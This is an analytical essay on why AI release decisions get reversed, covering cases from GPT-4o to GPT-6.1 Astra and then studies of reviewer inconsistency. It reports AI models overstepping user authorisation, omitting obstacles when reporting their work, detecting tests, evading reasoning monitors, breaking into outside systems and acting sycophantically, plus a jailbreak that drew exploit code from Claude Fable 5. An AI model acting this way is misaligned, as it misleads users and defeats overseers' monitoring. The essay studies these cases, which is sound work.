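OpenAI watched early use for two days, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. That night staff changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a few days of bad behaviour could have reached many people.

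Of the five things that can change between two decisions, OpenAI documented only new evidence. Pressure is hard to separate from evidence, because a user's complaint gives the company information about the model and also adds pressure to withdraw it. But the model's behaviour, as OpenAI described it, is enough to explain the rollback.

OpenAI changed its standard only afterwards, so the new standard cannot have caused the reversal. It promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good. It also said it would:

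- add tests for sycophancy to the launch process;
- sometimes let volunteers try a model in an "alpha" phase before launch;
- give more weight to hands-on testing;
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

Under the new process, the testers' doubts could have stopped the update. OpenAI did not say how strong such doubts must be to block a release, so the decision still depends on judgment.

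### Claude Fable 5: launch and suspension

The GPT-4o rollback was OpenAI's own decision. With Claude Fable 5, a government overruled the developer three days after launch.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic described as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 was available to everyone, while Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work through Project Glasswing. In the month before launch, Anthropic had doubled the number of staff working on its cybersecurity safeguards. It also set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless.

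According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total trying to break those safeguards. None had found a "universal jailbreak", a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour. Anthropic had warned at launch that people would probably find narrower jailbreaks.

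At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a government export control directive requiring it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users.

The directive did not require a general shutdown, as CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* pointed out, although some coverage described it as an order to disable the models worldwide. The government therefore overruled Anthropic's approval only for foreign users, and Anthropic withdrew the models from Americans because it could not tell the two groups apart. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the directive an escalation in the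 use of export controls and advised companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality.

The government acted after it learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way to get past some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, so it had a financial reason not to damage the company. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) cited a Semafor report in which a person close to the White House said that Amazon had alerted the government. Amazon did not confirm this.

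### What Anthropic and the administration disagreed about

Anthropic objected on the day of the directive. The letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and the company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It did not think this justified withdrawing a product that hundreds of millions of people could use. It argued that the same standard would prevent every leading developer from releasing a new model, because nobody knows how to make one that fully resists jailbreaks. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

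Over the following two weeks, Anthropic tested whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done in the Amazon report. Several less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had given access only to routine defensive work, which its classifiers had been blocking as an extra margin of safety.

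David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers and was formerly the administration's lead adviser on AI, gave the administration's side on X on 13 June. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak, and that officials had asked Dario Amodei to fix it or take the model down. According to Sacks, Amodei refused, so the administration "reluctantly" imposed the controls, and it wanted to lift them as soon as Anthropic patched the flaw. Sacks disputed that the jailbreak was minor, saying it gave access to abilities that Anthropic itself had wanted the government to regulate as a cyberweapon.

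Anthropic found that the bypass had produced nothing an attacker could not get from a weaker model, but Sacks was worried about what else it might produce, since Fable 5 has the abilities of Mythos 5 behind its safeguards. If a technique works for easy flaws, a variation on it might work for hard ones, and the comparison with weaker models would then offer little reassurance. The best test would be to try the technique on flaws that only Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic said that the technique had exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but the results it published were mostly about what other models could do.

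The claim that Amodei refused a fix remains an allegation. Sacks said his post reflected what he believed after talking with people inside and outside government, so at least some of it was second-hand. Anthropic did not mention any request for a fix in its statement of 12 June or its announcement of 30 June. Both sides could be describing the same conversation. If officials asked for a fix or a withdrawal and Amodei replied that the flaw was too minor to justify either, they could have taken his disagreement about the facts as a refusal.

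The documented reason for the suspension is new evidence in the Amazon report, which the government did not have when Fable 5 was released. Other explanations are only alleged. Semafor cited a person who said the White House acted partly because it suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak. Anthropic was also suing the Pentagon at the time, after a dispute over the use of its models in autonomous weapons. This raises the suspicion that the suspension was retaliation, though Sacks denied any connection.

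Chance may have mattered too. Anthropic observed that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak. Other officials with the same report might have asked for a patch within a week and left the model on sale.

### Why Fable 5 came back

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day, after being unavailable for nearly three weeks.

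By then Anthropic had worked with the government to train a new classifier, which it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, the system tells the user and passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. If Anthropic was right that weaker models could do the same things, the classifier added false alarms but prevented very little harm.

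Anthropic also promised the government early access to new models and help with testing them. It agreed to notify officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and to share the safeguards it builds in response. It would also show them its threat reports before publication, take part in a government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, and set up teams for joint research.

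Anthropic began drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft has four criteria: how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion, based on Anthropic's evidence. Such a scale could have given both sides a standard before their dispute began, although the companies drafting it have an interest in which jailbreaks count as severe.

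All five kinds of change could have contributed to the government's decision to lift the controls:

| Possible change | What happened between 12 and 30 June | Evidence that it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Anthropic added the new classifier | Documented change; Sacks had named a patch as the condition |
| Evidence | Anthropic, Amazon and officials reviewed the report; Anthropic tested weaker models | Documented by Anthropic; its effect on officials is unknown |
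| Standard | Officials may have decided to tolerate narrow jailbreaks | None public |
| Interests or pressure | Anthropic made its commitments; customers went without the models | Commitments documented; their influence is unknown |
| Chance | Different officials may have judged the same file differently | None public |

The timing fits both sides' accounts. Sacks had said the government would lift the controls once Anthropic fixed the flaw, and it did so after Anthropic built the classifier. Anthropic had called the directive a misunderstanding, and both sides had studied the evidence by the time the controls ended. If the government had lifted them before the classifier existed, the new evidence would be the better explanation. But Anthropic announced the test results, the classifier and the commitments on the day the controls ended, and it did not quote any reason from the government.

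Two details suggest that the classifier is not the whole explanation. According to Anthropic, government testers thought highly of both the old and new safeguards, which makes it less clear why a patch was essential. The first model to return was Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards than Fable 5. The government approved it for selected American organisations, which suggests that officials cared about who had access as well as the bypass. Neither detail rules out the simplest explanation, that officials wanted a patch and got one.

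### Adult mode: advice in January, a decision in March

OpenAI withdrew its plan for an "adult mode" in ChatGPT before releasing it. Sam Altman announced the feature, which would have let adults have sexually explicit text conversations, in October 2025. He had not told his own staff first, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*.

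OpenAI has a panel of outside advisers called the Council on Well-Being and AI, which includes experts in psychology and neuroscience. When the company briefed them on its plans in January 2026, they objected unanimously, the *Journal* reported. They argued that AI-generated erotica could make users emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find ways around the age checks. One member warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach".

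Usage and error figures supported the worry about minors. OpenAI's age-detection system classified about 12% of minors as adults, and ChatGPT had about 100 million underage users a week. At that rate, the system would treat about 12 million minors as adults, though many of them would never look for the feature.

The council could advise but had no power to stop the launch. OpenAI postponed the feature but said it was still coming. On 25 March, the *Financial Times* reported that the company had shelved it indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) relayed the report, which described two earlier delays and opposition from staff, advisers and investors. OpenAI said it wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before making a product decision, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating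 from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026).

The advisers' objections probably contributed, but they cannot explain the timing on their own, because OpenAI had known about them since January and had kept planning to launch. Something else must have changed by late March, or the objections must have gained support inside the company.

OpenAI may have paused ChatGPT's erotic mode because its priorities had changed. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI pauses ChatGPT erotic mode "indefinitely"* (2026) described the decision as part of a shift towards core products as competition from Anthropic and Google intensified. OpenAI had also closed its video app, Sora, earlier that week, which the council's worries about erotica do not explain. The investors' opposition is another possible reason for the pause. Commercial pressure may have favoured caution in this case, although it usually seems like a reason to release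 too much.

OpenAI's own explanation amounts to a change of standard, since in March it wanted research before deciding on a feature it had been willing to announce before such research in October. The advisers' arguments, the error rate and the investors' opposition all come from press reports, which do not establish how much each influenced the decision.

It is also doubtful that OpenAI ever approved adult mode for release. Altman, its chief executive, had promised the feature publicly, which made it embarrassing to drop, but his promise did not establish that it was safe enough. *OpenAI Faces Backlash Over ChatGPT 'Adult Mode'*, a March 2026 entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, classed the feature as a "hazard" because it could plausibly cause harm but had caused none. It will cause none while OpenAI withholds it, so the advisers may never learn whether they were right.

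### GPT-6.1 Astra: a late refusal

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, in October 2026, but said on 28 September that it would not. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within what users had authorised or on how it reported its work to them (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*).

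Jain described a trade-off between a model that stops at every obstacle, which is safe but lazy, and one that keeps going, which may do things nobody authorised. GPT-6.1 was less lazy than earlier models, and its tendency to keep going may have caused both its main improvement and its main fault.

There is no public evidence that OpenAI's leadership had approved GPT-6.1 or that the Safety Advisory Group had recommended it. Unless one of them had, the decision not to release it was a late refusal rather than a reversal, and the chain of reviewers worked as OpenAI's framework intended. Several headlines described OpenAI as scrapping or dropping the release, but setting a planned date doesn't mean approving a release. Product teams have to choose dates before testing ends, and a review is useful only if it can change them.

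The documented cause of the refusal is evidence from internal tests. Both faults Jain named concern behaviour, so the refusal also fits OpenAI's promise after GPT-4o to let behavioural problems block a launch. OpenAI may also have become less tolerant of oversteps between the spring and September. Its models had broken into Hugging Face in July, and a few days before the refusal it had disclosed that its models had accessed public information on two US government websites. That it became less tolerant is speculation, because OpenAI did not publish the standard that GPT-6.1 failed to meet.

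OpenAI does not appear to have released GPT-6.1 since. On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, as reported in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). In between, it briefly paused training its most capable systems and resumed after cutting off the models' internet access.

The release of GPT-6.2 was a new decision about a new model, so it did not reverse the refusal of GPT-6.1, but it does raise the question of whether OpenAI fixed the earlier model's faults. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quoted the system card's finding that the model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But OpenAI, describing GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller model Sol together, also reported that they were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". The way GPT-6.1 reported its work was one of the two reasons for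 withholding it.

This does not prove that OpenAI lowered its standard for release. The card compares GPT-6.2 with GPT-6, and GPT-6.1 may have been much worse than either. OpenAI also said it had expanded its monitoring for misaligned behaviour and restricted the least guarded version of GPT-6.2 to a smaller group of approved users. Closer monitoring can reduce the residual risk from a model with the same fault.

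Other results in the card were less reassuring about that monitoring. GPT-6.2 showed more signs than GPT-6 of detecting when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI was also under commercial pressure, as it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and Anthropic was days away from listing its shares. Nobody has produced evidence that this pressure affected the decision. The most useful missing evidence is GPT-6.1's scores on the tests later given to GPT-6.2, which would show whether the model had improved or OpenAI had accepted a fault that it refused to accept in September.

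## Inconsistency: how many reversals chance alone produces

Different officials might have left Claude Fable 5 on sale, and different reviewers might have refused GPT-6 Astra. Outsiders can't know, because each file went through one chain of people once. Researchers in other fields have had two groups judge the same files, or have studied courts where something similar happens routinely. The groups disagree so often that a second review at a company could reverse many refusals without new evidence, new safeguards or pressure.

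### One reversal rate, three kinds of reviewer

In the earlier screening example, the first reviewer refused 34 of 100 proposals, 18 of them unsafe and 16 safe. Suppose the company sends all 34 to a second reviewer. The table compares a second reviewer who is exactly as accurate as the first and judges independently, one who is much more accurate, and one who clears 45% of proposals at random without reading them.

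| Second reviewer | Unsafe proposals cleared (of 18) | Safe proposals cleared (of 16) | Refusals reversed | Unsafe share of those cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally accurate (clears 10% of unsafe, 80% of safe) | 1.8 | 12.8 | 43% | 12% |
| Much better (clears 2% of unsafe, 95% of safe) | 0.36 | 15.2 | 46% | 2% |
| Random (clears 45% of everything) | 8.1 | 7.2 | 45% | 53% |

The excellent reviewer and the random reviewer, who never opens the file, have almost the same reversal rate. Someone who saw only those rates could not tell which reviewer was which, even though the random reviewer releases more than 20 times as many unsafe proposals.

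Let *v* be the share of the first reviewer's refusals that are really unsafe, *x* the share of those unsafe proposals that the second reviewer clears, and *y* the share of the safe ones that the second reviewer clears. The reversal rate is

*R* = *vx* + (1 − *v*)*y*

and the unsafe share of what the second reviewer clears is *vx*/*R*. Someone who knows only *R* has one equation with three unknowns. Even if they also know that *v* is 18/34, a reversal rate of 45% fits a reviewer who clears 96% of the safe proposals and no unsafe ones. It fits equally well a reviewer who clears 85% of the unsafe proposals and no safe ones. To tell these apart, somebody has to find out how the cleared proposals turned out, which is the purpose of an outcome test.

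The equally accurate reviewer, whose only advantage over the first is a fresh look, reverses 43% of refusals. If the same person also re-read the 66 approvals, they would refuse 14.6 of them, the same number they cleared among the refusals. Interchangeable reviewers produce equal numbers of reversals in both directions, on average. But 14.6 is 43% of the refusals and only 22% of the approvals, so the rarer verdict will have a higher reversal rate and look less reliable.

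This gives a company a rough way to check whether chance explains its reversals. If a second panel reviews both approvals and refusals, and nearly all its reversals go in one direction, chance is a poor explanation. Most companies could not use this check because their second panels see only refusals, which can be reversed in only one direction.

### The same paper before two committees

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, accepts about a quarter of submitted papers. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the conference in 2014, wanted to know how much those decisions depended on who made them. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) describes how they chose 170 of the 1,678 submissions at random and sent each to two separate committees. They assigned reviewers to the committees at random, but assigned area chairs, who lead the discussion of each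 paper, by hand so that both committees had the necessary expertise.

After four papers dropped out, the committees disagreed on 43 of the remaining 166, or 26%. Each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

The 2021 organisers repeated the experiment with about five times as many papers. They gave a random 10% of papers two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers, then split these people at random between two copies of each paper (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*). No senior chair oversaw both copies, and the committees did not know that a second copy existed.

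The committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23%. When one committee accepted a paper, the other refused it 50.6% of the time, and when one refused a paper, the other accepted it 14.9% of the time. Both percentages come from the same 203 disagreements, which split almost evenly, with one set of committees accepting 107 of the papers and the other accepting 96.

Committees that accepted papers by lottery at the same rate would have disagreed on 35% of them. The real committees disagreed on 23%, which is better, but not by a wide margin. The 23% may also slightly understate their disagreement, because 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing the reviews are counted as agreements. Without those papers, the figure is 27%.

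Afterwards the organisers showed the chairs the other committee's reviews and received comments on 99 of the disputed papers. The chair said the paper was borderline and there was no real disagreement in 48% of the answers, stood by the original decision in 45%, and thought the other committee was right in only 7%.

Some disagreements arose because one committee found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed. If a second panel at an AI company found such a flaw, it would have been in the file all along, and its discovery would have depended on who read the file. The flaw would still look like new evidence, and the second panel could honestly say that it had learned something.

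On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous, but the two committees reached opposite decisions. A company therefore should not assume that a second panel would agree with a unanimous first one.

The experiment had a flaw that probably affected the results a little. Authors knew about the two copies, and some put more work into answering the reviews of the copy that seemed more likely to be accepted. For 50 papers, they replied only to the committee that gave the higher scores, so the two committees were not judging quite the same case.

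There is also good reason to expect a release panel to agree more often than conference reviewers do, because it has a narrower question about risk to answer and sometimes a written threshold. Conference reviewers are supposed to judge whether a paper is novel and interesting, and reasonable people differ about that. Choosing which papers to highlight with a talk is even more a matter of taste, and when the two sets of NeurIPS committees did so, they picked 29 and 25 papers and agreed on three.

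### Noise audits and what they separate

*Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) discusses this kind of variation in medicine, law, business and food inspection. A noise audit measures it by having several people judge the same cases separately, then comparing their answers. Beygelzimer and colleagues described the NeurIPS experiments as noise audits.

Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019) quotes an interview in which Kahneman, a psychologist, traced his interest in noise to an insurance company that wrote up routine, made-up cases for an experiment. Insurance executives expect some disagreement between their underwriters, who set premiums. Next Big Idea Club's *Noise* reports that in one study this noise was five times what they expected. The same article mentions a study of criminal judges in which the average sentence was seven years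 and two judges chosen at random differed by 3.5 years.

Noise has three parts, which strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* defines with examples from courts, insurance and radiology. In a company that reviews AI releases, they might look like this:

- Level noise is a difference in overall severity. One specialist refuses a third of all files and another refuses a tenth.
- Pattern noise is a difference over particular cases. Two specialists refuse equally often, but one worries more about biology and the other about hacking, so they refuse different files.
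- Occasion noise is a difference within one person. A specialist refuses a file on Friday that they would have cleared on Tuesday.

If files reach reviewers at random, a company can estimate level noise from each reviewer's refusal rate. Estimating pattern noise requires several people to read the same files. Occasion noise is the hardest to measure, because one person has to judge the same file twice without remembering it.

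The 2014 NeurIPS scores give an idea of the proportions. Cortes and Lawrence treated the score that reviewer *j* gave paper *i* as a sum:

*score* = *f*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + *ε*ᵢⱼ

Here *f*ᵢ is the quality that all reviewers see in the paper, *b*ⱼ is how generous the reviewer is in general, and *ε*ᵢⱼ is the reviewer's particular opinion of that paper. This last term combines pattern and occasion noise. The estimated variances were 1.28 for quality, 0.24 for generosity and 1.27 for particular opinions. Generosity accounted for about 9% of the total variance.

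The organisers had already adjusted the scores for generous and harsh reviewers, as many companies might try to do, but half of the remaining variation came from individual opinion. When Cortes and Lawrence simulated committees of three reviewers whose scores varied in this way, the second committee agreed with about 63% of the first one's acceptances. The real figure was about 50%, and the difference is within the margin of error for so few papers. Ordinary differences of opinion could therefore explain most, possibly all, of the inconsistency without any bias against particular papers.

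Less noise would not necessarily mean better decisions. Cortes and Lawrence imagined two committees that both chose papers by counting the references, and so would agree perfectly but still choose badly. The researchers even saw some value in variation, since consistent mistakes might shut out one type of paper every time. The same reasoning applies when every release panel would overlook a danger for the same reason, although variation may help less there because a single panel that happens to approve may be enough to cause the harm.

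### Canadian refugee appeals

Sending every case to two panels is expensive, and AI companies may not want to do it. *Judicial Errors* (Norris, 2017) presents a way to estimate inconsistency without doing this, using a court where cases already pass through two stages.

A Canadian government board decides refugee claims, and people it refuses can ask the Federal Court to review the decision. In the first stage, one judge reads the documents and decides whether the claimant has an "arguable case". Judges let about 14% of applicants through and give no written reasons. In the second stage, usually a different judge holds a full hearing, and 44% of those claimants succeed. Most of them then go back to the board for a new decision. Overall, 6% of applicants to the court succeed.

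Judges take turns at first-stage duty, and the judge on duty receives all the waiting files, unsorted, usually on a Monday. A computer program fits the second-stage hearings into judges' schedules. Norris checked claimants' gender and region of origin and found no sign that lenient judges received stronger cases. So over enough files, each judge sees roughly the same mix of cases.

Suppose Judge A and Judge B each let 14 claimants in 100 through. If both can recognise the 14 strongest cases, their claimants should do equally well at the hearing. If Judge B is partly guessing, some of B's 14 will have weak cases, and more of them will fail than of A's. The hearing is therefore a check on the first stage, even though the second judge can also be wrong. It works because the second judge applies similar criteria and rarely looks up who made the first decision.

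Of the claimants let through by a judge at the 10th percentile, 37% went on to succeed, compared with 56% for a judge at the 90th percentile. This gap hardly changed when Norris adjusted for how many claimants each judge let through and how strict the second judges were.

That comparison ranks judges of similar severity but does not measure the size of their errors. To estimate that size, Norris used a model in which a judge approves a claimant if *r* > *γ* + *ε*. Here *r* is the strength of the case, *γ* is the judge's severity, and *ε* is an error that varies from case to case and is always zero for a perfectly consistent judge. Norris assumed particular shapes for the distributions of *r* and *ε*. He also used whether decisions were made late in the week or at noon, because timing seemed to affect how strict judges were but not how accurately they read a case.

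A typical judge's errors varied about as much as the strength of the cases. Two judges who approved the same share of claimants would disagree on 13.2% of cases, and each would refuse 57.6% of the claimants the other approved. If each had instead approved 14% of claimants at random, they would have disagreed on 24% of cases, and each would have refused 86% of the claimants the other approved.

These estimates assume that different judges make unrelated errors about the same case. If their errors overlapped as much as the model allows, the figures could be as low as 3.6% of cases and 15.2% of approvals. Norris thought unrelated errors were more realistic because he found little sign that particular pairs of judges shared an outlook. If judges had disagreed mainly over how to interpret the law, like-minded pairs should have agreed unusually often. They did not, so he concluded that most errors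 came from misjudging the facts of the individual case.

The court occasionally assigned the same judge to both stages. In those cases, the judge's errors at the two stages had a correlation of 0.32, so a judge was more likely to approve a claimant they had already let through than the strength of the case would explain. A company that lets the same specialist work on both the first review and the appeal would probably lose some of the benefit of the appeal in the same way.

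Experience made judges much more consistent. Norris estimated that judges in their first year would refuse 74% of the claimants whom an equally severe colleague approved. This fell to 54% after one year, 45% after five and 30% after ten. A heavier workload reduced consistency only among judges with less than five years' experience. AI companies adopted their first capability thresholds in 2023, so nobody has ten years' experience of applying them, and the models change faster than refugee law.

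The first stage also turned away many claimants who could have won. Norris estimated that 19.4% of claimants would succeed if everyone had a full hearing, more than three times the actual share. He warned against treating this as a forecast, since judges with seven times as many hearings might decide them differently. Still, the estimate suggests how many winnable claims an inconsistent first stage can turn away when nobody reviews its refusals.

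### Why average approval rates hide most of the disagreement

Comparing how often reviewers approve sets only a lower limit on their inconsistency. If one approves a share *a*₁ of cases and another a share *a*₂, and both see a similar mixture, the share on which they disagree must be at least the difference between *a*₁ and *a*₂, and may be far larger.

In the screening example, two equally accurate reviewers would each refuse 34 proposals in 100 but disagree on 29 of the 100. Judging from their refusal rates alone, they could disagree on anywhere from 0, if they refuse the same 34, to 68, if they refuse none in common. The law professor Fischman likewise pointed out that data from courts where a single judge hears each case give a range of possible inconsistency but not its exact level.

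Norris's results show how wide that gap can be. One of the Canadian judges let through 70% of claimants, and four let through less than 5%. These differences in severity alone meant that the average pair had to disagree on at least 8% of cases. His estimate of actual disagreement, for all pairs of judges, was 23.1%. Another version of *Judicial Errors*, which relies less on assumptions about the shapes of the distributions, reports a minimum of 17% in its abstract, two and a half times the minimum from existing methods.

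Norris describes a 1974 study with a similar result. Partridge and Eldridge gave 50 American district court judges identical cases and asked what sentences they would impose. The sentences varied widely, but judges who were always harsh or always lenient accounted for little of the variation.

A company that monitors its specialists' refusal rates will find the one who refuses everything. It may then ask all its specialists to aim for a similar rate. That would reduce level noise, but they would still refuse different files. Managers would see matching averages and could easily conclude that the problem was gone.

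### When the second reviewer knows the first verdict

At OpenAI, the chief executive receives the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation before making a decision. It makes sense for the advice to inform the decision, but reading a recommendation may make someone more likely to agree with it, and their agreement is then weaker evidence that it was right.

In England's breast cancer screening programme, two trained readers examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for more tests, and further readers settle disagreements. Some centres hide the first reader's decision from the second and others show it. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared the two practices for 1,119,191 women.

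When the first reader wanted to recall a woman, the second reader disagreed 38.6% of the time if they could not see that decision and 33.0% of the time if they could. The difference is about what we would expect if second readers who knew the first verdict copied it in one case out of seven and otherwise judged independently. When the first reader saw nothing wrong, knowing this made almost no difference to the second reader.

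Seeing the first decision therefore influenced second readers mainly towards recall, and when they agreed with it, doubtful cases could skip the further check. Where the first decision was hidden, the centres recalled slightly fewer women in the end (3.96%, compared with 4.16%) and found cancer at about the same rate. A slightly larger share of the women they recalled had cancer.

Cooper and colleagues did not assign centres to hide or show the first reader's decision, so other differences between centres may explain part of this. First readers, who had no earlier verdict to influence them, also recalled fewer women when the second reader could not see their decisions. However, the final recall rate followed the same pattern within six centres that used both methods.

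Readers seem to defer more to experienced colleagues. De Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023), in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, studied 83,265 sets of mammograms in Scotland, where second readers start without the first reader's opinion but can choose to look at it. Second readers agreed with the first more often when the first reader had more experience than they did, and less often when the first reader had less. The researchers could not tell which second readers had looked at the first opinion, and found no significant link between agreement and the cancer detection rate.

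Executives who defer to their specialists in the same way add little evidence by agreeing with them. Deference also lowers the reversal rate without improving anyone's judgment. If the equally accurate second reviewer in the first table copies the first verdict half the time, the reversal rate falls from 43% to about 21%, but the unsafe share of the proposals they clear stays at 12%. A company might mistake the lower rate for an improvement in its first reviewers.

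A simple remedy is for the second reviewer to record a verdict before seeing the first one, then read the first reviewer's reasons and change their mind if persuaded. The company then keeps both the independent judgment and the benefit of discussion. This takes more time, because the second reviewer has to work through the evidence without a guide.

Independent second looks can also find real dangers. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 mammograms that two readers examined without seeing each other's decisions. The second reader recalled 612 women whom single reading would not have recalled. Of these recalls, 82 found cancer and 530 were false alarms. Disagreement between two readers is partly chance, but some of it comes from one reader catching a cancer that the other missed.

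### How much disagreement to expect about AI safety

The 2021 NeurIPS experiment included one measurement close to a safety screen, since reviewers could flag papers for ethics review over concerns such as privacy problems or harmful uses. Among the duplicated papers, one set of committees flagged 23 and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Random flagging would have produced an average overlap of about 0.6 papers, so the reviewers were responding to something in the papers. But when one committee flagged a paper, there was only about a 13% chance that the other did too. Beygelzimer and colleagues attributed this to reviewers' uncertainty about what they were supposed to flag.

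The next table compares the rarer verdict in each setting with what a lottery would produce.

| Reviewers | Rarer verdict | How common | Not repeated by a second reviewer or committee | Same figure under a lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS committees, 2014 | Accept | 26% | 49% | 74% |
| NeurIPS committees, 2021 | Accept | 23% | 51% | 77% |
| Canadian judges of equal severity | Allow a hearing | About 14% | 58% | 86% |
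| English mammogram readers, first decision hidden | Recall | 5% | 39% | 95% |
| NeurIPS ethics flags, 2021 | Flag | About 2.5% | 87% | 97% |

None of these rates comes from AI release panels, which could do better or worse. The mammogram readers did best compared with a lottery. They have extensive training and must read at least 5,000 mammograms a year, and tests soon reveal whether the women they recall have cancer. A release panel sees few frontier models and may never learn whether a refused one was dangerous, which makes its work more like ethics flagging. But it may have weeks to study each file. Even if an independent second panel reversed 40% or 50% of a company's refusals, chance would still be a plausible explanation.

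A company could measure its own rate with a noise audit, but it would need many cases. Suppose the true rate of disagreement between two panels is 25%. With 20 cases, the standard error of the estimate is about 10 percentage points, so the company could easily observe anything from 10% to 40%. With 200 cases, the standard error is about 3 points. No company releases 200 frontier models, so the audit would have to use realistic invented cases, as the insurer's did, or ordinary product launches. Reviewers may take less care over invented cases, which would exaggerate the noise.

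Occasion noise is easier to measure in AI graders because a company can give one the same file 100 times, with no memory of earlier attempts. But 100 matching answers could all repeat one mistake, as with the committees that count references. Comparing two graders built by different companies would be a better test for such mistakes, and comparing their answers with those of experts who had not seen them would be better still.

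When people check an automated verdict, it matters whether they see it before forming their own. De Vries and colleagues cite a study in which an AI system's incorrect opinion influenced radiologists at every level of experience, and the least experienced most. Staff paged by OpenAI's monitoring system are in a similar position, because they know the system's verdict before they begin their review.

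## Bias: testing whether overruling made decisions better

Biased reviewers lean towards either release or refusal more than the evidence on risk justifies, whereas inconsistent reviewers make mistakes in both directions. A product team's enthusiasm or a safety team's fear of blame can cause this bias.

People can also disagree about how much risk to accept without anyone being biased. Specialists with a 1% limit would refuse a release that has a 3% chance of being dangerous, while a chief executive with a 5% limit would approve it. The higher limit is a judgment about values, though outsiders might object to it. The chief executive would be biased if they accepted the 1% limit but estimated the risk at 0.5% because the launch was a week away.

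When an executive approves a release that specialists refused, the file looks the same whether the executive tolerates more risk or judges it less accurately. One way to distinguish the two is to hold the number of releases fixed. Suppose the specialists rank 100 proposals from safest to riskiest, and the executive releases 80, of which 7 prove unsafe. If the first 80 on the specialists' list include only 5 unsafe ones, a greater tolerance for risk cannot explain the other 2, because a more tolerant executive could have released the same number by going further down the list. A company can make this comparison only if its specialists record how risky they think each proposal is, and many reviewers record only a yes or a no.

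### The outcome test

Economists have long used outcomes to look for bias in lending. If a bank demands more from one group of borrowers than from another, the loans it does make to the first group should default less often. An outcome test of overruling works in a similar way. It compares overruled cases with similar cases that the higher reviewer left alone, and it depends on four premises:

1. The recorded outcome captures what the reviewers were supposed to achieve.
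2. The two groups of cases looked equally risky to the first reviewer.
3. The higher reviewer overruled by choice, and circumstances did not force the decision.
4. Someone can observe how both groups turned out.

If all four hold, a higher reviewer who overrules only because of better private knowledge will mostly pick out the first reviewer's mistakes. The overruled cases should then turn out better than the others. If they turn out worse, the higher reviewer must often have relied on something else.

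An executive who sincerely overrates a new classifier will do as badly on the test as one who wants a bonus. A bad result therefore shows that overruling made decisions worse, but not why the executive did it.

The first premise often fails for AI releases, because executives are supposed to weigh benefits to customers as well as risks. An executive who knowingly accepts slightly more risk for a very useful product will look worse on a test that measures only harm.

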